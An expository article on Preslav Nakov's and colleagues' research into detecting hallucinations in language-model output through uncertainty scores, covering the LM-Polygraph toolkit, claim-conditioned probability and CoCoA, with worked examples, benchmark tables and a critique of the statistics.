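# Preslav Nakov's work on detecting language-model hallucinations through uncertainty

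## Model uncertainty and the LM-Polygraph toolkit

Preslav Nakov is a professor and department chair of natural language processing at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He has spent much of his career studying false information and ways to detect it. His MBZUAI faculty page, *Preslav Nakov*, lists fact-checking, propaganda, "fake news" and media bias among his subjects. He was previously a principal scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where he led Tanbih, a large project with MIT. Researchers in this field now also check text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes present a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. In a 2023 keynote, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, Nakov listed fact-checking the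 output of such models among his current work.

Fact-checking systems usually compare a statement with an outside source, such as a database or an encyclopedia. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, co-written with Nakov, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) object that such sources are incomplete and costly to store, and propose using evidence from the model instead. A language model computes a probability for every word it writes, and a low probability may indicate that the model lacks the fact. Uncertainty quantification uses such signals to calculate how unsure the model is of its output. The open question in all of this work is how much fact-checking can be done this way.

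*LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the toolkit at a conference in December 2023. Its twelve authors include Maxim Panov, Timothy Baldwin and Artem Shelmanov, but not Nakov. Nakov joined them as a co-author on two later papers built on the toolkit. One is the 2024 paper above, which scores individual claims. The other, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), compares the available methods across eleven tasks.

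### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one, often the most probable, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

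The simplest uncertainty score, maximum sequence probability, is one minus the probability the model gives its whole answer. If a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and gives "George" a probability of 0.8 and then "Eliot" a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the score is 0.28.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use an uncertainty score as a hallucination detector by setting a threshold and flagging whatever scores above it. Two measures let researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the false claim scores higher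 in five of the six pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.83. PR-AUC summarizes how precisely a score picks out false claims as the threshold moves. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are false, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 is poor if 30% of the claims are false and rather good if 5% are.

This would be nearly enough for a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, because it produces one set of probabilities over a short fixed list of mutually exclusive labels. With text, many different outputs mean the same thing. If the model had begun its answer with "It was", at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the product would drop to 0.19 and the uncertainty score would jump to 0.81, although the authorship of *Middlemarch* had become no less certain. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to output "France's capital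 is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". This uncertainty doesn't matter, because both sentences give the same answer.

Combining token probabilities into one score is also difficult. Their product shrinks with every token, so long answers look doubtful just for being long. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, corrects for length and has a minimum of 1. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a twenty-token sentence contains a year at probability 0.2 and every other token is at 0.99, its perplexity is 1.09, lower than the 1.18 of the two-token "George Eliot". Tokens also depend on the ones before them, and Vashurin and colleagues point out that a false claim early in a text can lead to more false claims later.

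Even if we could read the probabilities perfectly, they would mix two kinds of uncertainty that Kang and colleagues distinguish. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and they tie it closely to hallucination. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, for instance when a question has several good answers. If someone asks for the title of any George Eliot novel, the probability should be spread across several titles.

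### The families of methods

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) covers 19 methods, and in practice the choice among them depends first on what access to the model is available. White-box methods need the model's token probabilities, its internal states or a copy of the model. Black-box methods need only the output text, so they also work with commercial chatbots that expose nothing else.

The methods that need the least computation use the **token probabilities** of a single answer. They include maximum sequence probability, perplexity and entropy. Entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not write. It is the sum of −p log p over all candidates for a position, so it is zero when one candidate has all the probability and large when many share it. In the example, "George" has probability 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for other names. If "Charlotte" holds all of the 0.2, the entropy is 0.50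 (with natural logarithms). If twenty names hold 0.01 each, it is 1.10. Maximum sequence probability is the same in both cases. Pointwise mutual information compares each token's probability with and without the prompt, which takes some extra computation.

**Sample-diversity** methods generate several answers to one question and measure how much they disagree. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers, so it still treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to fix this. The model first generates a set of answers, and they found that fewer than 20 are often enough. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs using natural language inference, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It receives each answer together with the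 question, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups instead of sentences.

Kuhn and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. If the answers are "Paris" at 0.5, "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94 but semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because two answers with a combined probability of 0.9 now have the same meaning. (The formula in the appendix to *LM-Polygraph* averages the probabilities in a group instead of adding them, which would give 0.59 here.) When Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a collection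 of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a collection of questions about given passages. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers rather than comparing them.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, however many answers are sampled. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the answers form a single group and the score is low. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's inventors, acknowledged this when a later paper on it appeared in *Nature*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that" (University of Oxford, 2024).

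Several black-box methods apply the same idea without probabilities. They build a table of similarities between every pair of answers, using either an inference model or the share of words the two answers have in common, and reduce the table to one number. The simplest method counts the groups of equivalent answers. Another computes a smoother version of that count from the table's eigenvalues. A third, called eccentricity, places the answers as points in space and measures their scatter around the centre.

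**Density** methods measure how unusual the input is and ignore the probabilities of the answer. The model represents a text internally as a long vector of numbers, h. The Mahalanobis distance method fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, to the vectors of training texts, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It scores a new text by (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), which is large when h lies far from the centre relative to the spread of the training data. After fitting, this takes very little computing. But the method needs the training data, which Fadeeva and colleagues note is a problem for most general-purpose models. It also fails to detect ambiguity in a question that is otherwise ordinary.

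**Ensemble methods** run several versions of a model, such as separately trained ones, and measure how much their probabilities differ. Vashurin and colleagues call this a very strong baseline for classification. For a model with billions of parameters, it multiplies the computing and storage needed, and they leave it out of their benchmark.

**P(True)**, which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and measures the probability of the token "True" in the reply. The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. The method requires a second pass through the model. A black-box variant prompts the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

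The 2023 paper rates the requirements as follows:

| Family | Access | Computing | Memory | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy of one answer | White-box | Low | Low | No |
| Semantic entropy | White-box | High | Low | No |
| Similarity between sampled texts | Black-box | High | Low | No |
| Density of internal representations | White-box | Low | Low | Yes |
| Ensembles | White-box | High | High | Yes |
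| P(True) | White-box | Medium | Low | No |

### The 2023 release and its first results

Before LM-Polygraph, research groups tested these methods on different tasks and in ways that did not allow comparison. LM-Polygraph is a Python library that gives the methods a common interface and works with open models such as LLaMA-2. In the paper's example, the model BLOOMz-3B answers "Who is George Bush?" with "President of the United States", and the library returns an uncertainty of −6.86. Such scores can be used to rank answers, but a user can't tell from one score alone whether to believe the answer.

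The second part of the release, a chat website, was meant for that person and displayed a confidence beside each answer. Users could pick an open model of up to 13 billion parameters, or use the black-box methods on ChatGPT or GPT-4 with their own access key. To turn raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1, the developers sorted the answers in a validation set into bins by uncertainty and computed the average quality in each bin. A new answer received the average of its bin. For quality they used measures such as ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text an answer reproduces in the same order. With ROUGE-L, a confidence of 0.6 meant that answers with similar uncertainty had averaged 0.6 on overlap with a reference, though most users would probably have read it as a 60% chance that the answer was true.

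The third part was a benchmark, with scripts to run any method on six datasets for question answering, summarization and translation. The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna-v1.5 and LLaMA-2. Each method's score was its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if dropping the most uncertain outputs helps no more than dropping outputs at random, and 1 if it removes the worst outputs first. The figures below use ROUGE-L to measure output quality and list Vicuna first and LLaMA-2 second.

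| Method | CoQA (questions) | XSum (summaries) | WMT14 (German to English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.44 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.08 / −0.08 | 0.12 / −0.17 | 0.00 / −0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | −0.02 / −0.07 |

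The simplest score was useful for question answering. It reached 0.66 for Vicuna on bAbI, another question set, where the answers average one token. No method worked well on XSum, which asks for very short summaries of news articles. The best result on either model was 0.16.

The uncertainty scores may do worse on XSum because a summarizer has to choose what to mention, while the source sentence fixes what a translation has to contain. ROUGE-L gives a lower score to an accurate summary whose content differs from the reference, so some of the failure on XSum may lie in the measure of quality and not in the uncertainty scores. Answer length is a less likely explanation. Reference answers average 2.7 tokens in CoQA and 26.1 in XSum, but the German-to-English translations run to around 20 tokens, and the scores there are about as good as on CoQA. The paper names both XSum and WMT14 as the hard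 cases, which fits its summarization figures better than its translation figures.

Using more computation did not help much either. Semantic entropy needs several generated answers per question, yet on CoQA it scored level with, or slightly below, maximum sequence probability. P(True) was close to useless for models of this size. That need not contradict the favourable results from Kadavath's team, which Vashurin and colleagues say concerned models with at least 70 billion parameters. The 2023 authors concluded that the task was far from solved.

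The LM-Polygraph project page now lists 38 methods, twice the original number. Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2026) count more than forty, including calibration methods, in their conference tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The software can use token probabilities from commercial services that supply them, so hosted models are no longer always limited to black-box methods. It also comes with examples for models that process images. The chat website is gone, and the developers mark it as obsolete and unsupported.

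Other groups use the library to compute uncertainty scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes all its scores from LM-Polygraph without changing any method. The software computes shared data, such as sampled answers and token probabilities, once per input, and every method reuses them, which makes it practical to run many methods side by side. Eleven of the 38 listed methods can score a single claim inside a longer text, a use that the 2023 paper's list of methods did not mention. One of the eleven is claim-conditioned probability, from the 2024 paper that Nakov co-wrote.

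## Separating doubt about a fact from doubt about wording

A model can give a word a low probability for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Suppose a model is writing a biography and has written "She studied". Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty here. Claim-type uncertainty is about which kind of fact to state next, such as her field of study or the year she graduated. Surface-form uncertainty is about which words to use for the same fact, such as "art" or "painting". Claim uncertainty is about the fact itself, such as whether she studied painting, sculpture or acting.

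Only claim uncertainty bears on whether the text is true. A biography is just as accurate if it omits the year of graduation, mentions it later in the text, or uses a synonym. But if the model spreads probability over several fields of study, it may not have learned the right one. A word's raw probability combines doubt about the fact, about which kind of fact to state, and about wording. Semantic entropy removes much of the doubt about wording but not the doubt about which kind of fact to state, and it needs several generated answers. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which the 2024 paper introduces, removes both kinds of doubt and needs only one answer.

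### How the score works

CCP is the probability of the meaning that the model expressed, given the text so far and the kind of claim it was making:

CCP(word) = P(meaning | preceding text, claim type)

The conditional probability of a meaning given its claim type is the probability of the two together, divided by the probability of the claim type. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type, so the numerator equals the probability of the meaning. This assumption is a simplification, because "Norwegian", for instance, might state a person's nationality or her native language.

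Both parts of the fraction are now sums over words. The top adds up the probabilities of all words that would express the same meaning, and the bottom adds up those of all words that would state a fact of the same kind. To sort the words, the method puts each alternative in place of the generated word, and an inference model compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the alternative counts as the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative counts as a different fact of the same kind. If it is neutral, the alternative counts as a different kind of claim and drops out of both sums. This gives

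CCP(word) = P(entailing words) / [P(entailing words) + P(contradicting words)]

where the generated word is itself one of the entailing words.

In a made-up example, a model writes "She studied painting", giving "painting" a probability of 0.40. "Art", at 0.10, entails the original, while "sculpture", at 0.15, and "acting", at 0.10, contradict it. The remaining 0.25 belongs to neutral words such as "abroad", which CCP leaves out, so CCP is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

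The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words. Function words such as "the" and "of" count as 1, so they don't change the product. If the claim has one other content word, with a CCP of 0.90 and a raw probability of 0.60, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.40. Maximum sequence probability would give 1 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.76.

A word's CCP is never lower than its raw probability, because the generated word always counts in the top sum and the bottom sum cannot exceed 1. CCP can therefore only lower a claim's uncertainty, which helps if it does so more for true claims than for false ones. Fadeeva and colleagues report that maximum probability mistakenly flags many more true claims than CCP does. Because CCP's scores are less noisy, they could also set a lower threshold for flagging, which in some cases let CCP find false claims that the other methods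 missed.

The method depends on the inference model's labels, which have to be looser than strict logic. Strictly, studying sculpture does not contradict studying painting, since someone can do both, and studying art does not entail studying painting. If the inference model labelled "sculpture" as neutral, the CCP in the example would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, even though the language model was no more certain. The paper lists this dependence as a limitation, because the inference model was originally trained for a slightly different use. In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna 13b wrote a year at a point where "Norway" was also a candidate, and the method left "Norway" out of the calculation, as intended.

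### From a text to highlighted claims

Applying CCP to a whole biography requires splitting the text into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact. In the experiments, GPT-4 did this, and an OpenAI model was then prompted to identify the words in the original sentence that supported each claim. This matching is necessary because the probabilities belong to the original words, not to GPT-4's rewording. Matching failed for about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13b, because the OpenAI model either declined to answer or returned words that were not in the text. The experiment excludes these claims.

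For each matched word, the software looks up the ten most probable alternatives. Since a token may be only part of a word, it uses beam search, which follows several continuations at once, to obtain whole words. DeBERTa-large, an inference model with 350 million parameters, then labels each alternative using only the words of the claim up to that point. The software multiplies the results to calculate the claim's uncertainty and highlights the claim if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold chosen on a validation set. It does not highlight words that also belong to a reliable claim.

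The paper illustrates this with a generated biography of Madonna that credits her with 20 Grammy Awards. CCP highlights the incorrect number of awards, while maximum probability highlights a true claim.

### The biography experiment

Potsawee Manakul and colleagues had earlier taken biographies written by GPT-3 and measured a different model's uncertainty about them. Fadeeva and colleagues objected that the second model might never have written that text. They had each model write its own biographies, so every model's output needed new labels. They labeled the English output with FActScore, a tool that splits text into atomic claims and checks each against Wikipedia. *FActScore* (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, defines a model's score as the share of its claims that the source supports. Fadeeva and colleagues' 2024 experiment used the verdicts on individual claims rather than this overall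 score.

The experiments covered seven models and four languages, with 100 biography prompts per language. The names in the English prompts came from a list GPT-4 generated of the most famous people since 1900. Each biography could be up to 256 tokens long. The table compares the English results for CCP with those for the best of the four other methods (maximum probability, perplexity, token entropy and P(True)).

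| Model | Claims | False | ROC-AUC: CCP | ROC-AUC: best other | PR-AUC: CCP | PR-AUC: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 3,824 | 29% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13b | 3,617 | 22% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Jais 13b | 1,407 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3,875 | 11% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

CCP has the highest ROC-AUC for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07, but the results are modest in absolute terms. Guessing would give Vicuna a PR-AUC of 0.22, so CCP's 0.24 is barely better. Maximum probability scored 0.18 for Vicuna, worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the claims it ranked as most doubtful were true. The clearest gain over guessing is for Jais, where CCP's PR-AUC is about twice the share of false claims.

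All methods got worse as the texts went on. The researchers suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones, and the share of true claims in Vicuna's biographies does fall with length.

People checked the claims in the other languages against Wikipedia. CCP led by 0.05 for Vikhr 7b in Russian (0.68 to 0.63) and for Jais in Arabic (0.66 to 0.61). For Yi 6b in Chinese, it scored 0.64, only 0.01 above P(True). For GPT-4 in Arabic, it scored just 0.56 ± 0.05, against 0.55 for maximum probability.

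The paper attributes the GPT-4 result to the small number of false claims, since 92.5% of the 200 checked claims were true and only 15 were false. This explanation seems incomplete. Having few false claims makes ROC-AUC noisy but does not push it towards 0.5, and Yi scored higher even though 94% of its claims were true. OpenAI's interface supplied only five alternatives per token, but in a test on Vicuna, going from ten alternatives to five lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.02. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo were the strongest models in the experiment and had the lowest scores, so stronger models may also make a larger share of their errors confidently.

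The authors also varied the parts of the method one at a time, using Vicuna's English biographies. The context for the inference model mattered most:

| Variant | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard CCP | 0.66 |
| Inference model sees only the two words | 0.64 |
| Inference model sees the whole sentence so far | 0.59 |
| Function words treated like other words | 0.63 |
| Lowest word score instead of the product | 0.64 |
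| Inference model with 22 million parameters | 0.66 |

With the whole sentence as context, the two texts are nearly identical, and the inference model labels too many alternatives as entailing. The other differences are within the paper's margins of error, which are 0.03 or more. An inference model one-sixteenth the size did just as well.

### The comparison with FactScore

CCP did better than FactScore, even though FactScore has access to Wikipedia. Two annotators checked 100 English claims generated by Vicuna 13b, and a claim counted as true only if both accepted it. CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 against these labels, and FactScore had 0.72. The authors conclude that uncertainty scores can be "a strong alternative" to tools that use an external source.

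That is a lot to rest on 100 claims, of which about 30 were false. A formula by Hanley and McNeil, which medical researchers use for diagnostic tests (for instance in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*), estimates the standard error of a ROC-AUC of A from the number of false claims n₁ and true claims n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

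with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For A = 0.78, n₁ = 30 and n₀ = 70, our own calculation gives a standard error of about 0.055, and so a 95% interval from roughly 0.67 to 0.89. FactScore's 0.72 is well inside it.

This does not settle the matter, because both methods scored the same claims. If a sample happens to contain easy claims, both results go up, so the difference between them varies less than either result does. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Calculating the covariance requires both methods' scores for every claim, which the paper does not print. The lead of 0.06 is not secure until someone runs a paired test with those scores. CCP's lead over the other uncertainty scores has better support, since it appears again on thousands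 of English claims labeled by FactScore.

The comparison also puts FactScore at a disadvantage. CCP produces a graded score, while FactScore gives only a yes or no, so its ROC-AUC reflects a single cut-off. For a yes-or-no method, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of false claims it catches and the share of true claims it accepts. Together with FactScore's reported accuracy of 77.2%, its ROC-AUC of 0.72 implies that it caught about 59% of the false claims and accepted about 85% of the true ones (again our calculation). This version of FactScore used ChatGPT with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and CCP would have more difficulty outperforming a better checker.

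Some of the human labels are debatable too. The annotators rejected "Sagan was a prolific writer", which FactScore accepted and CCP gave an uncertainty of 0.001. They also rejected "Van Gogh was a pastor", which CCP gave 0.141. The paper shows five examples where FactScore and the annotators disagree, and CCP is closer to FactScore in all of them. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

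### Later tests by other groups

CCP has also been one of the better scores in tests by researchers who did not develop it, though with a smaller lead. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20,751 claims from short answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.77, while the other scores were between 0.73 and 0.75. But with the threshold set so that four out of five flagged claims were false, CCP caught only 23.5% of the false claims. It also did worse outside English, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to an inference model trained on English.

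Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) ran a further test in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, using 9,359 human-labelled claims from 16 models. CCP scored 0.69, their own method 0.68, and token entropy, which needs no inference model, 0.67. Like CCP, their method looks for contradictions between candidate tokens, but it finds them with word statistics from Wikipedia. For example, "699" and "499" tend to have the same neighbours, so one can replace the other and change the fact. Among the claims each method ranked as most doubtful, theirs was more precise than CCP, at 78% against 69%.

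For whole answers, the benefit of removing doubt about wording is less clear. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 scores and found CCP among the most consistent across tasks and models. But CCP ranked answers similarly to maximum sequence probability, a simpler score, with a correlation of at least 0.78, and the simpler score did about as well or better on average.

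### What it costs to run

In MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (2024), Nakov contrasts CCP with fact-checking against an outside source, which takes much more computing. He says CCP uses only the model's internal probabilities, and "the model does this kind of computation anyway". The model does compute the probabilities anyway, but CCP also has to run the inference model on ten alternatives at each position. Fadeeva and colleagues measured the added time on 100 biographies by Mistral 7b. Generating and scoring took 18.5 seconds with maximum probability and 20.1 seconds with CCP, an increase of about 8%. With the smallest inference model, the increase was 3%.

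Those timings exclude claim extraction and matching, which the pipeline does with OpenAI's models. The two steps cost $40 for the four English models, or about 10 cents per biography. The paper acknowledges that this may be impractical in real applications and suggests using cheaper open models instead. Dentan and colleagues estimate that splitting text with a language model at least doubles the generation time, because the second model must write out all the claims again. They instead use rules to cut the text at punctuation and function words, which takes 0.2% of the generation time and always matches a claim to its tokens.

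Even though splitting took almost no time, they found that CCP added 124% to the generation time, using the same 350-million-parameter inference model that had added 8% in the 2024 paper. The hardware, the length of the texts and the context for the inference model all differed, and neither paper isolates the cause. In the 2026 test, the added time ranged from 40% to 163% on graphics processors. The low end came from a 70-million-parameter inference model, which also cut CCP's ROC-AUC to about 0.57. Its name indicates that it is a binary model, and CCP needs three labels to tell contradiction from neutrality, so this result may not contradict the 2024 finding that small inference models are good enough.

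Shelmanov was more cautious than Nakov in the MBZUAI article. He said of computational efficiency that "we're not at the point yet" where large-scale use is possible, "but we are getting there".

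## What makes an uncertainty score good

An uncertainty score can be useful in three ways. It can rank claims by risk, so that false claims tend to score higher than true ones. It can improve a system's results if the system withholds the answers with the highest scores. And it can provide a confidence that matches the quality of the answers, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

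A score can succeed at one of these abilities and fail at another. If it gives every true claim 0.98 and every false claim 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but anyone who read the numbers as probabilities of error would discard everything the model wrote. If 80% of a model's claims are true and every claim gets a confidence of 0.8, the confidence is accurate on average but doesn't distinguish false claims from true ones. The 2025 benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, including Nakov, tests all three abilities.

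### What dropping doubtful answers gains

For whole answers, the benchmark uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The calculation removes answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. Plotted against the share removed, these averages form a curve. PRR compares the area under the curve (AUC) with the areas for random removal and for perfect removal, in which the worst answers always go first:

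PRR = (AUC of the score − AUC of random) / (AUC of perfect − AUC of random)

For example, an uncertainty score might rank four answers, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The right answers have a quality of 1 and the wrong ones have a quality of 0.

| Answers removed | Quality of the rest: this score | Random | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
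| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.792 |

PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. For its detailed tables, however, the benchmark removes at most half of the answers. This limit excludes the row for three removed answers and lowers PRR to 0.25. The ROC-AUC of the same four answers is 0.75, because the wrong answer is more uncertain in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A PRR of 0.5 is therefore a better result than a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and two PRRs are comparable only if they use the same limit.

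ROC-AUC also requires every answer to be either right or wrong. A translation can be partly right, so researchers had to choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues object that these choices were arbitrary and made results incomparable. PRR accepts graded quality, but its results depend on the quality measure used. ROUGE-L, which the 2023 experiments used, rewards shared wording, so an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not" still scores well. The benchmark adds AlignScore, which uses another language model to check whether two texts agree, and COMET, a trained measure of translation quality.

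### Short answers and long ones

The benchmark covers eleven tasks: four sets of questions, two of translations, one of summaries, and biographies in four languages. The open models have 6 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmark also uses GPT-4o-mini to test black-box methods on questions. The table shows the average PRR for Stable LM 2 12B, then Mistral 7B. SAR weights tokens and sampled answers by how much they matter to the meaning. The degree-matrix score is the average dissimilarity between sampled answers.

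| Score | Questions | Translations and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Degree matrix, with an inference model | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.03 / −0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On question answering, no method clearly beats maximum sequence probability, the simplest one. Its advantage is largest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where it scores 0.52 on Stable LM's answers and the degree matrix scores 0.35. When an answer is a single letter, extra samples add little information beyond that letter's probability.

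Vashurin and colleagues also grouped all outputs by length. The PRR of maximum sequence probability falls from 0.71 for the shortest outputs (one or two characters) to 0.26 for the longest (211 to 1,000 characters). The PRR of the degree-matrix score is 0.64 for the shortest outputs and 0.63 for the longest, with a peak of 0.78 in between. They therefore recommend token probabilities for short answers and sample diversity for long ones.

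Those figures probably overstate the effect of length, because each length group mixes tasks. The degree-matrix score reaches 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but it does not exceed 0.31 on any single translation or summary dataset by the same quality measure. AlignScore averages below 0.1 for the summaries and above 0.8 for the translations. An uncertainty score that was higher for summaries than for translations would therefore get a high PRR in a mixed group, even if it did not separate good translations from bad ones. Within GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with the longest answers in the benchmark, the simplest score does better than the degree matrix on both models (0.35 to 0.27 and 0.47 to 0.34).

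Which uncertainty score performs best also depends on how quality is measured. On Stable LM's translations from German, maximum sequence probability has a higher PRR than the degree matrix when COMET measures quality (0.50 against 0.41), but a lower one when AlignScore does (0.11 against 0.31). AlignScore and this version of the degree matrix both rely on a model that judges whether texts agree, which may raise the degree matrix's PRR under AlignScore. The quality measure makes an even larger difference for conditional pointwise mutual information on Stable LM's summaries, where the PRR is 0.61 under ROUGE-L and 0.04 under AlignScore.

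P(True) is again mostly no better than random, and further results support the explanation that these models are too small. GPT-4o-mini gave useful confidence estimates in words or numbers on MMLU, where the best such method scored 0.44 and the best sampling method 0.32, although sampling still did better on trivia questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, including Nakov, 2026) reports a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on questions with one right answer, but only about 0.43 for two open models of 8 and 12 billion parameters.

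### CoCoA: multiplying two kinds of doubt

Token probabilities are sensitive to wording, while comparing sampled texts ignores the probabilities. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, which Nakov also co-wrote, multiply the two signals:

U(y) = u(y) × (1/M) × Σ [1 − s(y, yᵢ)]

Here u(y) is the model's uncertainty about its answer y, computed from token probabilities, such as 1 − P(y | x) or −log P(y | x). The yᵢ are M further answers sampled from the model, and a small model trained to compare sentences scores the similarity s of each one to y from 0 to 1.

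In the earlier example, "It was George Eliot" had a maximum-sequence-probability score of 0.81, mostly because of the words "It was". If nine of ten samples also name Eliot (similarity 1) and the tenth names someone else (similarity 0), the average dissimilarity is 0.1 and the CoCoA score is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.08. If only four name Eliot, the average dissimilarity is 0.6 and the score is 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49.

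The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk, a method for choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. The loss compares the chosen answer with others drawn from the model's own distribution. If the loss is 1 whenever the two answers differ, the expected loss is 1 − P(y | x), which is maximum sequence probability. If the loss is 1 − s, where s is the similarity between the answers, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA multiplies 1 − s by u(y). All three losses treat the model's other answers as the truth, so they measure the risk of disagreeing with those answers, not the risk of being factually wrong.

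The table gives the average PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, in that order, with at most half of the answers removed.

| Score | Questions | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.41 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.29 / 0.20 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.23 |
| CoCoA (product of the two) | 0.45 / 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.26 |
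| CoCoA Light | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.31 / 0.24 |

The product performed better than either of its parts in every case. Its gain over maximum sequence probability was 0.11 to 0.15 on translation and about 0.04 on question answering. Adding the parts instead of multiplying them worked less well, and so did averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of samples.

On summaries, the results for the separate parts contradict the benchmark's advice for long outputs. Sampling is nearly useless there for Llama and Mistral, while the simplest score works fairly well. The cause is hard to identify because *CoCoA* uses different models from the benchmark and measures a summary's quality by comparing it with the source document. With a combined score, the user does not have to know in advance which signal will fail.

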